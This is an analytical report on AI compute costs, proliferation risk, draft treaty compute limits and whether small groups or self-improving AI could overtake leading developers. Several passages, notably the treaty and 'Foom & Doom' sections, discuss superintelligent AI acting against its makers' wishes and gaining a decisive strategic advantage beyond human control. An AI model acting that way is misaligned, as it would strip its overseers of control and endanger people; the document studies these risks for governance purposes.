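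Experiments have found ceilings here as well, but the ceiling may differ between developers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance grows with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematical problems. The share of unseen problems that a model solved followed an S-curve. With the best method tested, a model with 8 billion parameters levelled off at about 61%. In a run of 100,000 chip-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second.

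The ceiling depended on the method. Using a more precise number format in one part of the model raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger models also had higher ceilings. A small group with a small model and a worse method could therefore plateau well below the leader, and more reinforcement learning would not help. Shared progress could still help the group later by making the larger model and the better method affordable.

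These ceilings may not be real limits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute can approximate part of the same training process. Only the S-curve has a ceiling, and how well either predicts later performance varies with the training data and the test. A good fit over part of a run is therefore weak evidence of where performance will end up.

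They also tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use its existing ones more often. If it mostly does the latter, the limits of imitation still apply. They gave a model 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

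The original model might have produced those strategies with more attempts. On most of the mathematical tests, it solved more problems than the trained model when both had 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the trained model solved 51% of the problems with 1,024 attempts, and the original solved 34%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a change in how often a model uses strategies it already has could explain both results. Their models had only 12 to 14 billion parameters and the training was short, so the effect of much longer training at the frontier remains an open question.

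### The years before convergence

Even if the formula is right, convergence is slow. In the $1,000 example, the gap doesn't fall to half its peak until year 9. With the older exponent of 0.057 it takes 25 years, because every date in the calculation comes 2.7 times later. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* accepts that the leader may pull away in the short term and that convergence may take a long time. It also proves that every measure would stay in the same class if compute grew more slowly, as a power of time instead of exponentially, so slower growth would only delay convergence.

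Convergence takes longer if the leaders keep some of their methods private. Suppose training methods still improve 2.8-fold a year for the leader, but only 1.67-fold for the follower. The gap in year 10 is then 0.21, larger than it ever gets when both have the same methods. The theorem still holds as long as some progress reaches the follower, but a small group might have to wait decades to benefit from convergence. In the theory, improvements that help larger training runs more have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's budget.

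Gundlach and colleagues see a "governance window" in the period when large developers are far ahead. Regulators can concentrate on a few companies, and those companies have time to learn how to make powerful models safe before everyone has them. But the companies can also use the window to accumulate power.

Under the theorem, the leader still has the better model every year, and where rewards depend on rank, even a tiny lead can be enough to win them. The follower's lag in years also keeps growing, just as it does whenever only the leader's budget rises. With the growth rates in the first table, the follower's model in year 10 is as good as the leader's was after 5.2 years, so the lag is 4.8 years. By year 20, the gap in loss has shrunk to 0.01, but the lag has doubled to 9.6 years.

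## The view that a fixed level of danger is what counts

A terrorist who wants help making a deadly virus needs a model that is good enough for the job, even if the leading developers have better ones. This is the idea behind the proliferation argument, which has three steps.

1. Some level of AI capability is enough for a catastrophe, either because a person could use the model to cause one or because nobody could control the model.
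2. Training a model to that level gets cheaper every year.
3. More and more groups can therefore afford to train one, until a malicious or careless group does.

None of these steps depends on the size of the leaders' lead. On an unbounded measure such as task length, a follower can fall further behind every year and still eventually pass every fixed level. In the projection from *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the follower can complete 6.3-hour tasks about three years after the leader can.

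The number of groups matters because small risks add up. If each group with a dangerous model independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is about 1% with ten groups and about 63% with 1,000.

*Is the cat out of the bag*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to powerful AI in general. Soon after one developer can build it, practically anyone might be able to, because computing gets cheaper and AI techniques are usually simple once discovered. Followers could catch up faster by stealing from frontier developers, but they wouldn't have to.

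### From mad science to compute limits

The argument is older than today's AI models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The numbers aren't meant seriously, but the rule has the same form as the proliferation argument, except that the falling requirement is intelligence instead of money.

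The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that until physicists worked it out.

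He hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing what almost everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. The hypothesis is broader than the proliferation argument because it also covers dangers from powerful states and from many people who each do a little harm.

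In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they decide to later. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop a model that does, or if somebody could modify it to do either.

This definition sets the dangerous level low enough to include a model that automates AI research, even if the model couldn't hurt anyone itself. Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, because they would struggle to contain it afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

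### Whether training is enough

Nobody has shown where the dangerous level is. Barnett says there are no clear points of no return and that developers can't tell what a model will be able to do before they train it. He concludes that governments should act early. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty if it requires little sacrifice, as may be true of his proposals to track chips and keep their production concentrated. The argument is weaker for halting AI development, which would sacrifice far more if the dangerous level turned out to be far off.

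A trained model may also not be enough on its own to cause the harm. Someone who wants to release a virus still needs materials, equipment and people who can do the laboratory work. If a model supplies only the knowledge, cheaper training removes one obstacle and leaves the others. A cyberattack has fewer physical requirements, so the argument about a fixed level of danger applies to it more directly.

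Some dangers could also depend on how much computing a group has when it uses the model. Barnett notes that if a model were dangerous only when it computed for a very long time on each problem, only large clusters might be able to run it that way. A small group might then be able to afford to train the model but not to run it long enough to carry out an attack.

### Why a fixed limit on training compute gets weaker

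A rule that limits training compute doesn't limit capability for long. As training methods improve, a run of the same size produces a more capable model each year. To keep capability constant, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the methods from improving.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty and propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They mainly worry that such an AI would act against its makers' wishes, so it would be dangerous even if its owner weren't malicious.

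The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no approval. The draft also bans further training of more than 10²³ FLOP on models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, because many of them are public and cannot be recalled.

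These limits are low. The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4, and between 50 and 100 models were above it in mid-2025. Denain and Wu's formula, at its middle values, puts the cost of a run that size at $2.2 million, so a small group could already afford to break the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and treat their numbers as guesses.

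Hardware rules are meant to make illegal runs impractical. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 50% utilisation and with a less precise number format, they take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

If training methods keep improving by a factor of g each year, a limit that starts at L₀ has to fall to

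$$L(t) = \frac{L_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

after t years to keep permitting the same capability. The table gives this limit for threefold and tenfold yearly improvement. It also shows how long an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

| Year | Limit, 3× a year (FLOP) | Limit, 10× a year (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s, 3× | Time on 16 H100s, 10× |
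|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²² | 12 weeks | 7 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10²¹ | 4 weeks | 18 hours |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ | 3 days | 11 minutes |

The ban would reach today's 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold after 4.2 years at the threefold rate and after two years at the tenfold rate. Barnett gives estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, a range that researchers dispute. At 60 times a year, the ban would reach the threshold in just over a year.

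The permitted cluster would also have to shrink. For an illegal run to keep taking two years, the 16-chip allowance would have to fall below one H100 after 2.5 years at the threefold rate, or after 1.2 years at the tenfold rate. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor all of them and think it would be wrong to try.

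Cheaper chips make a limit in FLOP harder to enforce, though they don't change how far the limit has to fall. If hardware price-performance keeps rising by a factor of 1.49 a year, the computing power of 16 H100s will cost about $68,000 in five years.

A falling limit would eventually cover harmless models too. After four years at the tenfold rate, it would reach 10²⁰ FLOP, about what it took to train AlphaFold. The draft treaty lets its technical body exempt safe uses, though, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

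### Restricting research instead

Scher and colleagues prefer to slow the improvement in methods by restricting research, although they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. If restrictions reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, the limit would take 25 years to fall as far as it otherwise would in about four.

They don't think regular cuts to the limit would be safe enough, because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the threefold rate. Another jump like that could make a limit obsolete with little warning, and a new way of building AI that needed far less compute could make the whole system of limits useless.

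The restrictions would be hard to enforce, but perhaps not impossible. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could look for unapproved methods in medium-sized training runs. But Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that monitoring people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

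### Time to prepare a defence

The main reply to the proliferation argument is that the leaders usually reach a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner accepts that AI could make massive attacks easier but rejects the conclusion that governments should try to stop its spread. She proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers" instead, which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian. According to *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, a buffer starts when somebody first demonstrates a capability, usually at high cost, and gives society time to adapt before the capability becomes widely available.

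In the earlier example with three developers, the buffer lasted two years. A developer could end it at once by releasing the model for anyone to download. The buffer is useful only if someone recognises the danger, and a leader may fail to do so.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could use the time to require leading developers to share information about dangerous capabilities and give trusted researchers secure access to the models so that they can test defences. Governments might also have to pay for defensive tools, since developers may not build them otherwise. Some tools would need new legal powers. For instance, an AI that protects a power company from hackers may need access to the company's private network and permission to act without waiting for a person.

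The reply applies best to the kind of hidden project considered here, because the gap between the leaders' models and a potential attacker's is widest when the attacker is an individual or a small group. It applies less well to a state that can train models close to the frontier.

Scher and colleagues don't think preparation is enough, because they expect at least one new technology to be both catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. Even where defence eventually succeeds, they expect a period when AI can attack important systems that nobody has yet made secure. They also answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This last argument is a reason to worry about the leading developers, but it doesn't show that a small group's model would be dangerous.

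### Software flaws

Software is the best case for defence, because a company that finds a flaw first can fix it before anyone uses it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both cases, when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that remains. If each side has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw, the attacker succeeds 39% of the time. When the chance rises to 50%, the attacker succeeds 94% of the time. When it rises to 99%, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time, because the defender has fixed almost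 every flaw.

The defender does better still with a stronger model. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws and the attacker finds 50%, the attacker succeeds only 5% of the time. The tests on Chrome's V8 software are consistent with this, since the strongest closed models could fully exploit flaws that Kimi K3 could not. A company that used the closed models to look for those flaws would have had a chance to fix them before Kimi K3 could exploit them.

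In the example, every fix takes effect immediately. In practice, a fix protects only the computers it is installed on, and old equipment may never receive one. A model that can exploit an old flaw therefore becomes less dangerous as people update their software, but it remains a threat to anyone who doesn't.

### Biology and uncontrollable AI

Diseases are harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues say that even a very capable program for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker program. If it did suggest a drug, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. A two-year lead in AI could be too short for that, and a larger lead in performance wouldn't necessarily speed up those steps.

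Besides relying on a cure, governments can restrict laboratory equipment and require companies that make DNA to check what their customers order. Even if everybody had a dangerous model, these measures could keep it from being enough to cause a catastrophe. Limits on training compute would help less here, because a specialised tool of AlphaFold's size needs only a hundredth of the compute that would trigger monitoring under the draft treaty.

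It is therefore uncertain how long a biological capability would stay dangerous. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology strongly favours the attacker, but their protein example is a plausible possibility rather than an experimental result. They also say the balance between attack and defence varies greatly in Garfinkel and Dafoe's military cases, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. It would be hard to draw a general rule about AI and defence from such different cases.

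If the danger is an AI that nobody can control, the leading developers may not be able to use their better models for defence, because those could be uncontrollable too. These developers might pause to work on safety, but others would keep catching up. In the three-developer example, if the large investor stopped when it reached Capability X at time 1, the small group would have almost as much effective compute as the large investor by time 3.

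## The view that a small group could overtake the leaders

A group that uses the leaders' methods on a much smaller budget stays behind them, so it could overtake them only with methods the leaders don't have. It might discover a way of building AI that needs far less compute, or get AI systems to do the research.

A formula from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shows how the two routes differ:

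$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. The right discovery would lower recalcitrance so much that a few people's effort would be enough to overtake the leaders. AI researchers would instead increase optimisation power.

### A method that needs far less compute

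Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which somebody will eventually discover. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden jump from unimpressive to superintelligent.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution changed it little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers. They can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, without a redesigned brain. Byrnes thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands.

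He guesses that training a human-level AI this way would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. His example is GPT-4, so that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Renting that much compute would cost about $45,000 at the middle values of Denain and Wu's formula. He thinks one gaming graphics card could do the training in many months, but expects researchers to use something like ten Nvidia H100 chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run of this size, but it would also let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, and those could finish the run in about two months at the same middle values.

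Byrnes doesn't defend the estimate in the post, and it depends on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. A different calculation gives a much wider range. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Running at that rate for twenty years would take 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $14,000 to $140 million in rented computing. The middle of the range would cost about $1.4 million, which a small group could afford if it knew the algorithm.

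The brain is proof that an efficient algorithm is possible, but not that a few people could find it. One objection is that somebody would have found it by now, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare, though he mentions Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as ideas that could have come years earlier. He also says that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without uncovering how the cortex works. He guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away.

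### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The idea that a small team could overtake everyone is older than language models. In a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky argued that a single project could build an AI that improves itself too quickly for the rest of the world to keep up. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains but can do far more, so he expected a few insights about intelligence to have very large effects. Each improvement would also make the AI better at finding the next one.

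His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, thought that intelligence consists mostly of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which many groups accumulate gradually. He therefore thought a lone project would have to outdo everyone else's research combined, while its competitors copied or bought whatever worked.

One fairly simple design, the transformer, now handles translation, programming and mathematics, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But achieving this took a large industry with enormous datasets and budgets, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

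Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that a small team could overtake the leaders, but thinks Yudkowsky puts too much weight on self-improvement. He believes an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at almost everything else, so the decisive jump would have happened before it started to improve itself.

### Two cheap inventions

Two of the most important inventions in modern AI took very little hardware.

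In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, three academics at the University of Toronto, trained an image-recognition network, AlexNet, on two consumer graphics cards in five to six days. AlexNet beat every better-funded competitor in that year's ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

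Their lead did not last long. They published the method and the code, and Google bought their company within months. Most strong entries in the 2013 contest used similar networks. Google won in 2014 and Microsoft in 2015.

Secrecy might not have kept them ahead for much longer, because someone else would probably have combined the same techniques within a year or two. Convolutional networks, the type they used, dated from the 1980s, and a Swiss group had already won image contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics cards.

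The transformer came from Google in 2017. Eight researchers trained their larger model on eight chips in three and a half days, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Renting that much computing today would cost about $50, not counting salaries or the versions they tried first. Google published the design, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later.

If a small group had invented the transformer and kept it secret, they would have had an excellent translation program, but they would have needed about 13,000 times as much compute to build GPT-3. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so secrecy would have helped Google much more than a group with eight chips.

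These cases support the claim that a few people can make a major discovery cheaply. They also suggest that the benefits go to whoever can afford to scale it up. But the transformer became famous because it improved with scale, and Byrnes has in mind a method that would reach superhuman ability without large scale. The two inventions don't rule out such a method, though neither is an example of one.

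### What the leaders could do with the same method

Suppose a small group spends $4 million on training, a leader spends $1 billion, and the group discovers a method that makes each operation 1,000 times as effective. While the method is secret, the group has four times the leader's effective compute. Once the leader adopts it, the leader again has 250 times the group's effective compute. Even if the leader never learns the method, it catches up in about 1.1 years by multiplying its spending by 3.5 each year, assuming both benefit equally from other improvements.

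A new method probably wouldn't make the leaders' equipment useless, either. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, compares AI methods to species on an evolutionary tree to estimate how closely related a future general AI would be to language models. It predicts that such an AI would use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. If so, much of the leaders' hardware and expertise would still be useful.

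Byrnes counters that the leaders may not have time to copy the new approach. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research and at most about two years. At the low end, a single training run could take it from irrelevant to superintelligent within a week. The leaders would see nothing worth copying until it was too late, and a small group might overtake them by keeping its method secret for a few months.

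A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes this, arguing that the first working version of a new method will probably be inefficient, so somebody with a huge cluster will get useful results from it first. The commenter expects a large cluster to produce a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core idea doesn't guarantee quick results either. A 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, but it took years of research to make them as good as they are.

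Byrnes replies to such arguments that something would have to slow progress *after* the AI becomes impressive, and he can't see what that would be. The commenter answers that early versions might need 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that closing that gap would take a while.

The two also interpret the history of game-playing programs differently. Byrnes cites AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, as an AI that went from skilled to superhuman with very little extra work. The commenter estimates that a similar climb took 30 to 300 times more compute. If Byrnes is right that human-level training costs $45,000, that climb would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million, which is about what a small group can spend. But the commenter expects slower progress in practice, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 1.2 standard deviations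 of human ability. At that rate, the same climb of about 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times the compute and cost $1.7 billion. A small group's chances therefore depend as much on how quickly the new method improves with compute as on how cheaply it reaches human level.

Secrecy is another weak point. Byrnes himself thinks that progress towards the new method depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results, which the leaders can read too. He also expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such an AI once the method is known, so a small group that lost its secret would face many new competitors as well as the leaders.

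Byrnes expects the AI itself, rather than the discoverers, to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and he doubts that anyone will know how to make it do what they want. In this scenario, a group could overtake the leaders and then lose control of what it had built.

### AI that does AI research

The second route is a feedback loop. A better model finds better training methods, which produce a better model, which finds still better methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would make progress speed up without any increase in human researchers or computing. In their model it does so if

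$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so this term equals 1. The last term measures how much capability rises as methods improve, which they put at 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for many benchmarks. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

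Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its models, which had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when the gain was roughly zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. They think the staff's figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the return for each point to keep rising.

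The result is sensitive to the first term. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, as in another estimate in the paper, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If the true productivity gain was only twofold, however, the figure would be about 4% a point, which is too low in either case.

An acceleration could also be brief. If two steps of training each use half of the compute and AI removes almost all of the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by only about half. Further progress then depends on the other step, which AI may not be able to improve.

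### Who gains from the loop

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the pace of research with an equation that helps to compare a leader with a small group:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the quality of training methods and Ȧ is how fast it improves. F is research effort, which combines experimental compute (K) with researchers' labour (L). The exponent φ shows whether better methods make further ideas easier or harder to find, θ is a constant, and λ is at most 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because it falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

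Once AI systems do the research, compute provides labour as well as experiments. OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, 500 times a small group's $10 million. If λ is 1, and both start with the same methods and models, the larger developer progresses 500 times as fast. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the larger developer still progresses 22 times as fast, and the small group would need a very long head start.

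Compute could also limit the loop for everyone. More or better AI researchers might make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing and designing them more carefully, in which case labour and compute are substitutes. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test, labour and compute are complements, and extra researchers soon have to wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to test whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements. The elasticity of substitution is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements, and they estimated it at 2.58 when they counted raw compute. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if it could replace labour.

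They then counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make the two perfect complements. The result reversed because frontier models grew so quickly that each large experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper.

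The threshold for an explosion in this loop depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, φ + λ must exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If they are complements, φ alone must exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion without AI.

The data can't settle the question because there are only 27 observations and the researchers had to assume that every company kept the same ratio of research compute to training compute throughout. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

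Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that shortages of compute would probably slow the loop of AI improving AI only in its later stages. He and his colleague Thomas Houlden guessed that full automation of AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These estimates assume that the stock of chips stays fixed, so they don't imply that a small stock would be enough. A small group would find it much harder to catch a leader that made three years of progress in one.

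A company with a better model also earns more, which lets it buy more computing power to build the next model, and the cycle repeats. A hidden project can't fund itself this way, because selling access to its model would reveal that it exists.

### A small group with an AI researcher

The small group's best hope is to automate AI research with a model that someone else has trained. A few chips are enough to run a frontier model, so Barnett warns that running one that can automate AI research could be enough to drive rapid progress in training methods. A group could download such a model, if one were available, or rent access to it.

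With $10 million, a small group could rent about 570 chips for a year at $2 an hour each, using some to run AI researchers and the rest to run experiments. That is enough for a serious research programme on small models, but the leaders would run the same programme on a far larger scale, probably with better models that they hadn't released.

The group might do better by searching for methods that the leaders haven't looked for. Algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs so far, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers with growing amounts of compute had no reason to search for anything else. AI researchers restricted to a fixed amount of compute might find methods that make better use of small runs. A small group would have good reason to give them that task, and its experiments would need little compute because it would be working on small models.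 Nobody knows whether such methods could lead to highly capable models.

The evidence on autonomous AI researchers is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. The test supplies the original code and data, so it is stronger evidence that AI could help a small group catch up on known work than that AI could make new discoveries.

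Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, puts the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index does not measure how much faster the work goes. It also describes a company with enormous amounts of compute, so it is weak evidence of what the same model could do with a few hundred chips.

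The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing to a test at a small group's scale. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) used it to estimate an AI agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which human researchers are better value than the agent. Human labour costs very roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement in speed. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. A group that spent $1 million on such agents might therefore gain little over one that spent $10,000.

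The agents' curve comes from a single run, and newer models may do better. The study also leaves out people and AI working together, as the technology news site The Decoder points out. A small group would probably work that way.

### Observations that would favour this view

The strongest evidence for the first route would be a method that matches a good language model on many kinds of task with a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute. A large saving on one narrow task would be much weaker evidence, since specialised programs such as AlphaFold already need little compute. Byrnes's account would look much more plausible if the method's inventors could take it from toy problems to expert-level work within weeks on a few dozen chips, and still more plausible if the leaders knew the method existed and failed to reproduce it for a year.

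Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Using AI labour instead of human labour could make the experiment cheaper. The view that a small group could overtake the leaders would gain support if teams with plenty of AI labour and few chips made nearly as much progress as teams with many chips, or if AI agents in contests like the NanoGPT speedrun kept finding improvements as their budgets rose to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

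A small group that had overtaken the leaders would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence against this view than it would be in most fields.

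## How fast chips and training methods cut the cost

The examples so far have mostly divided the cost of a fixed capability by 4.5 each year, which is a factor of 1.5 for better chips times a factor of 3 for better training methods. The evidence supports the figure for chips quite well, but the figure for methods is far less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates of the methods factor, and their error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 a year.

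### Chips

Epoch AI measures how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys each quarter, adjusted for inflation. Since 2023, that figure has grown by an average factor of 1.49 a year, but the growth has been uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips, grew to a majority of new spending. A group that waits a single year may therefore gain a lot from better chips or nothing at all.

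A longer record shows a similar rate of improvement. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. Among the fastest chips of each year, speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training, rose by 68.7% a year and launch price by 22.7%. Speed per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.37 a year (1.687 ÷ 1.227). Those prices are not adjusted for inflation, and allowing for 2.5% inflation a year would raise the factor to about 1.41. Pilz and colleagues cite an older finding that the price-performance of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, which is also a factor of about 1.41 a year.

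Part of the long-run gain came from changes that chip designers can make only once. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and special units for multiplying matrices in 2017, which together made such arithmetic roughly ten times faster. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold jump adds about 14% a year, so without it speed per dollar would have risen only about 1.2-fold a year. Halving the number of bits in each number also usually doubles the speed, but Nvidia's chips have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that such gains can continue.

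Memory has improved much more slowly. Among the fastest chips, memory capacity per dollar rose by only 5.8% a year, and the speed at which data moves in and out of that memory rose by 5.6%. A chip waiting for data can't use its extra arithmetic speed, so a training run may gain less than the headline figure suggests.

Neither Epoch AI nor Del Sozzo and colleagues measure rents, which are what a small group would probably pay. Rents depend on how scarce chips are as well as how good they are. Under Denain and Wu's formula, if the rent for the same chip rose from $2 to $3 an hour, a training run would cost 50% more, which would cancel a year of average progress. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year, so demand would have to grow even faster for a shortage to last. Over several years rents should roughly follow the price of new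 chips, but over one year a shortage could easily outweigh any improvement in the hardware.

### Fitting a curve to published losses

Training methods have no listed prices, so researchers have to work out how much the methods have improved by comparing models that also differ in size, data and training compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, did this with hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. In a simplified form, the study fitted

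$$L = L_{\infty} + A\,(C\,g^{\,t})^{-\alpha}$$

which is the usual scaling law with effective compute in place of raw compute. Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g is the yearly improvement in methods. The best fit put g at about 3, which means that a given loss takes a third as much compute each year. The study covered only pre-training. A recalculation with newer data gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64.

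The interval is wide because newer models tend to be larger as well as better designed. If compute and methods improve together, many combinations of α and g fit the data almost equally well.

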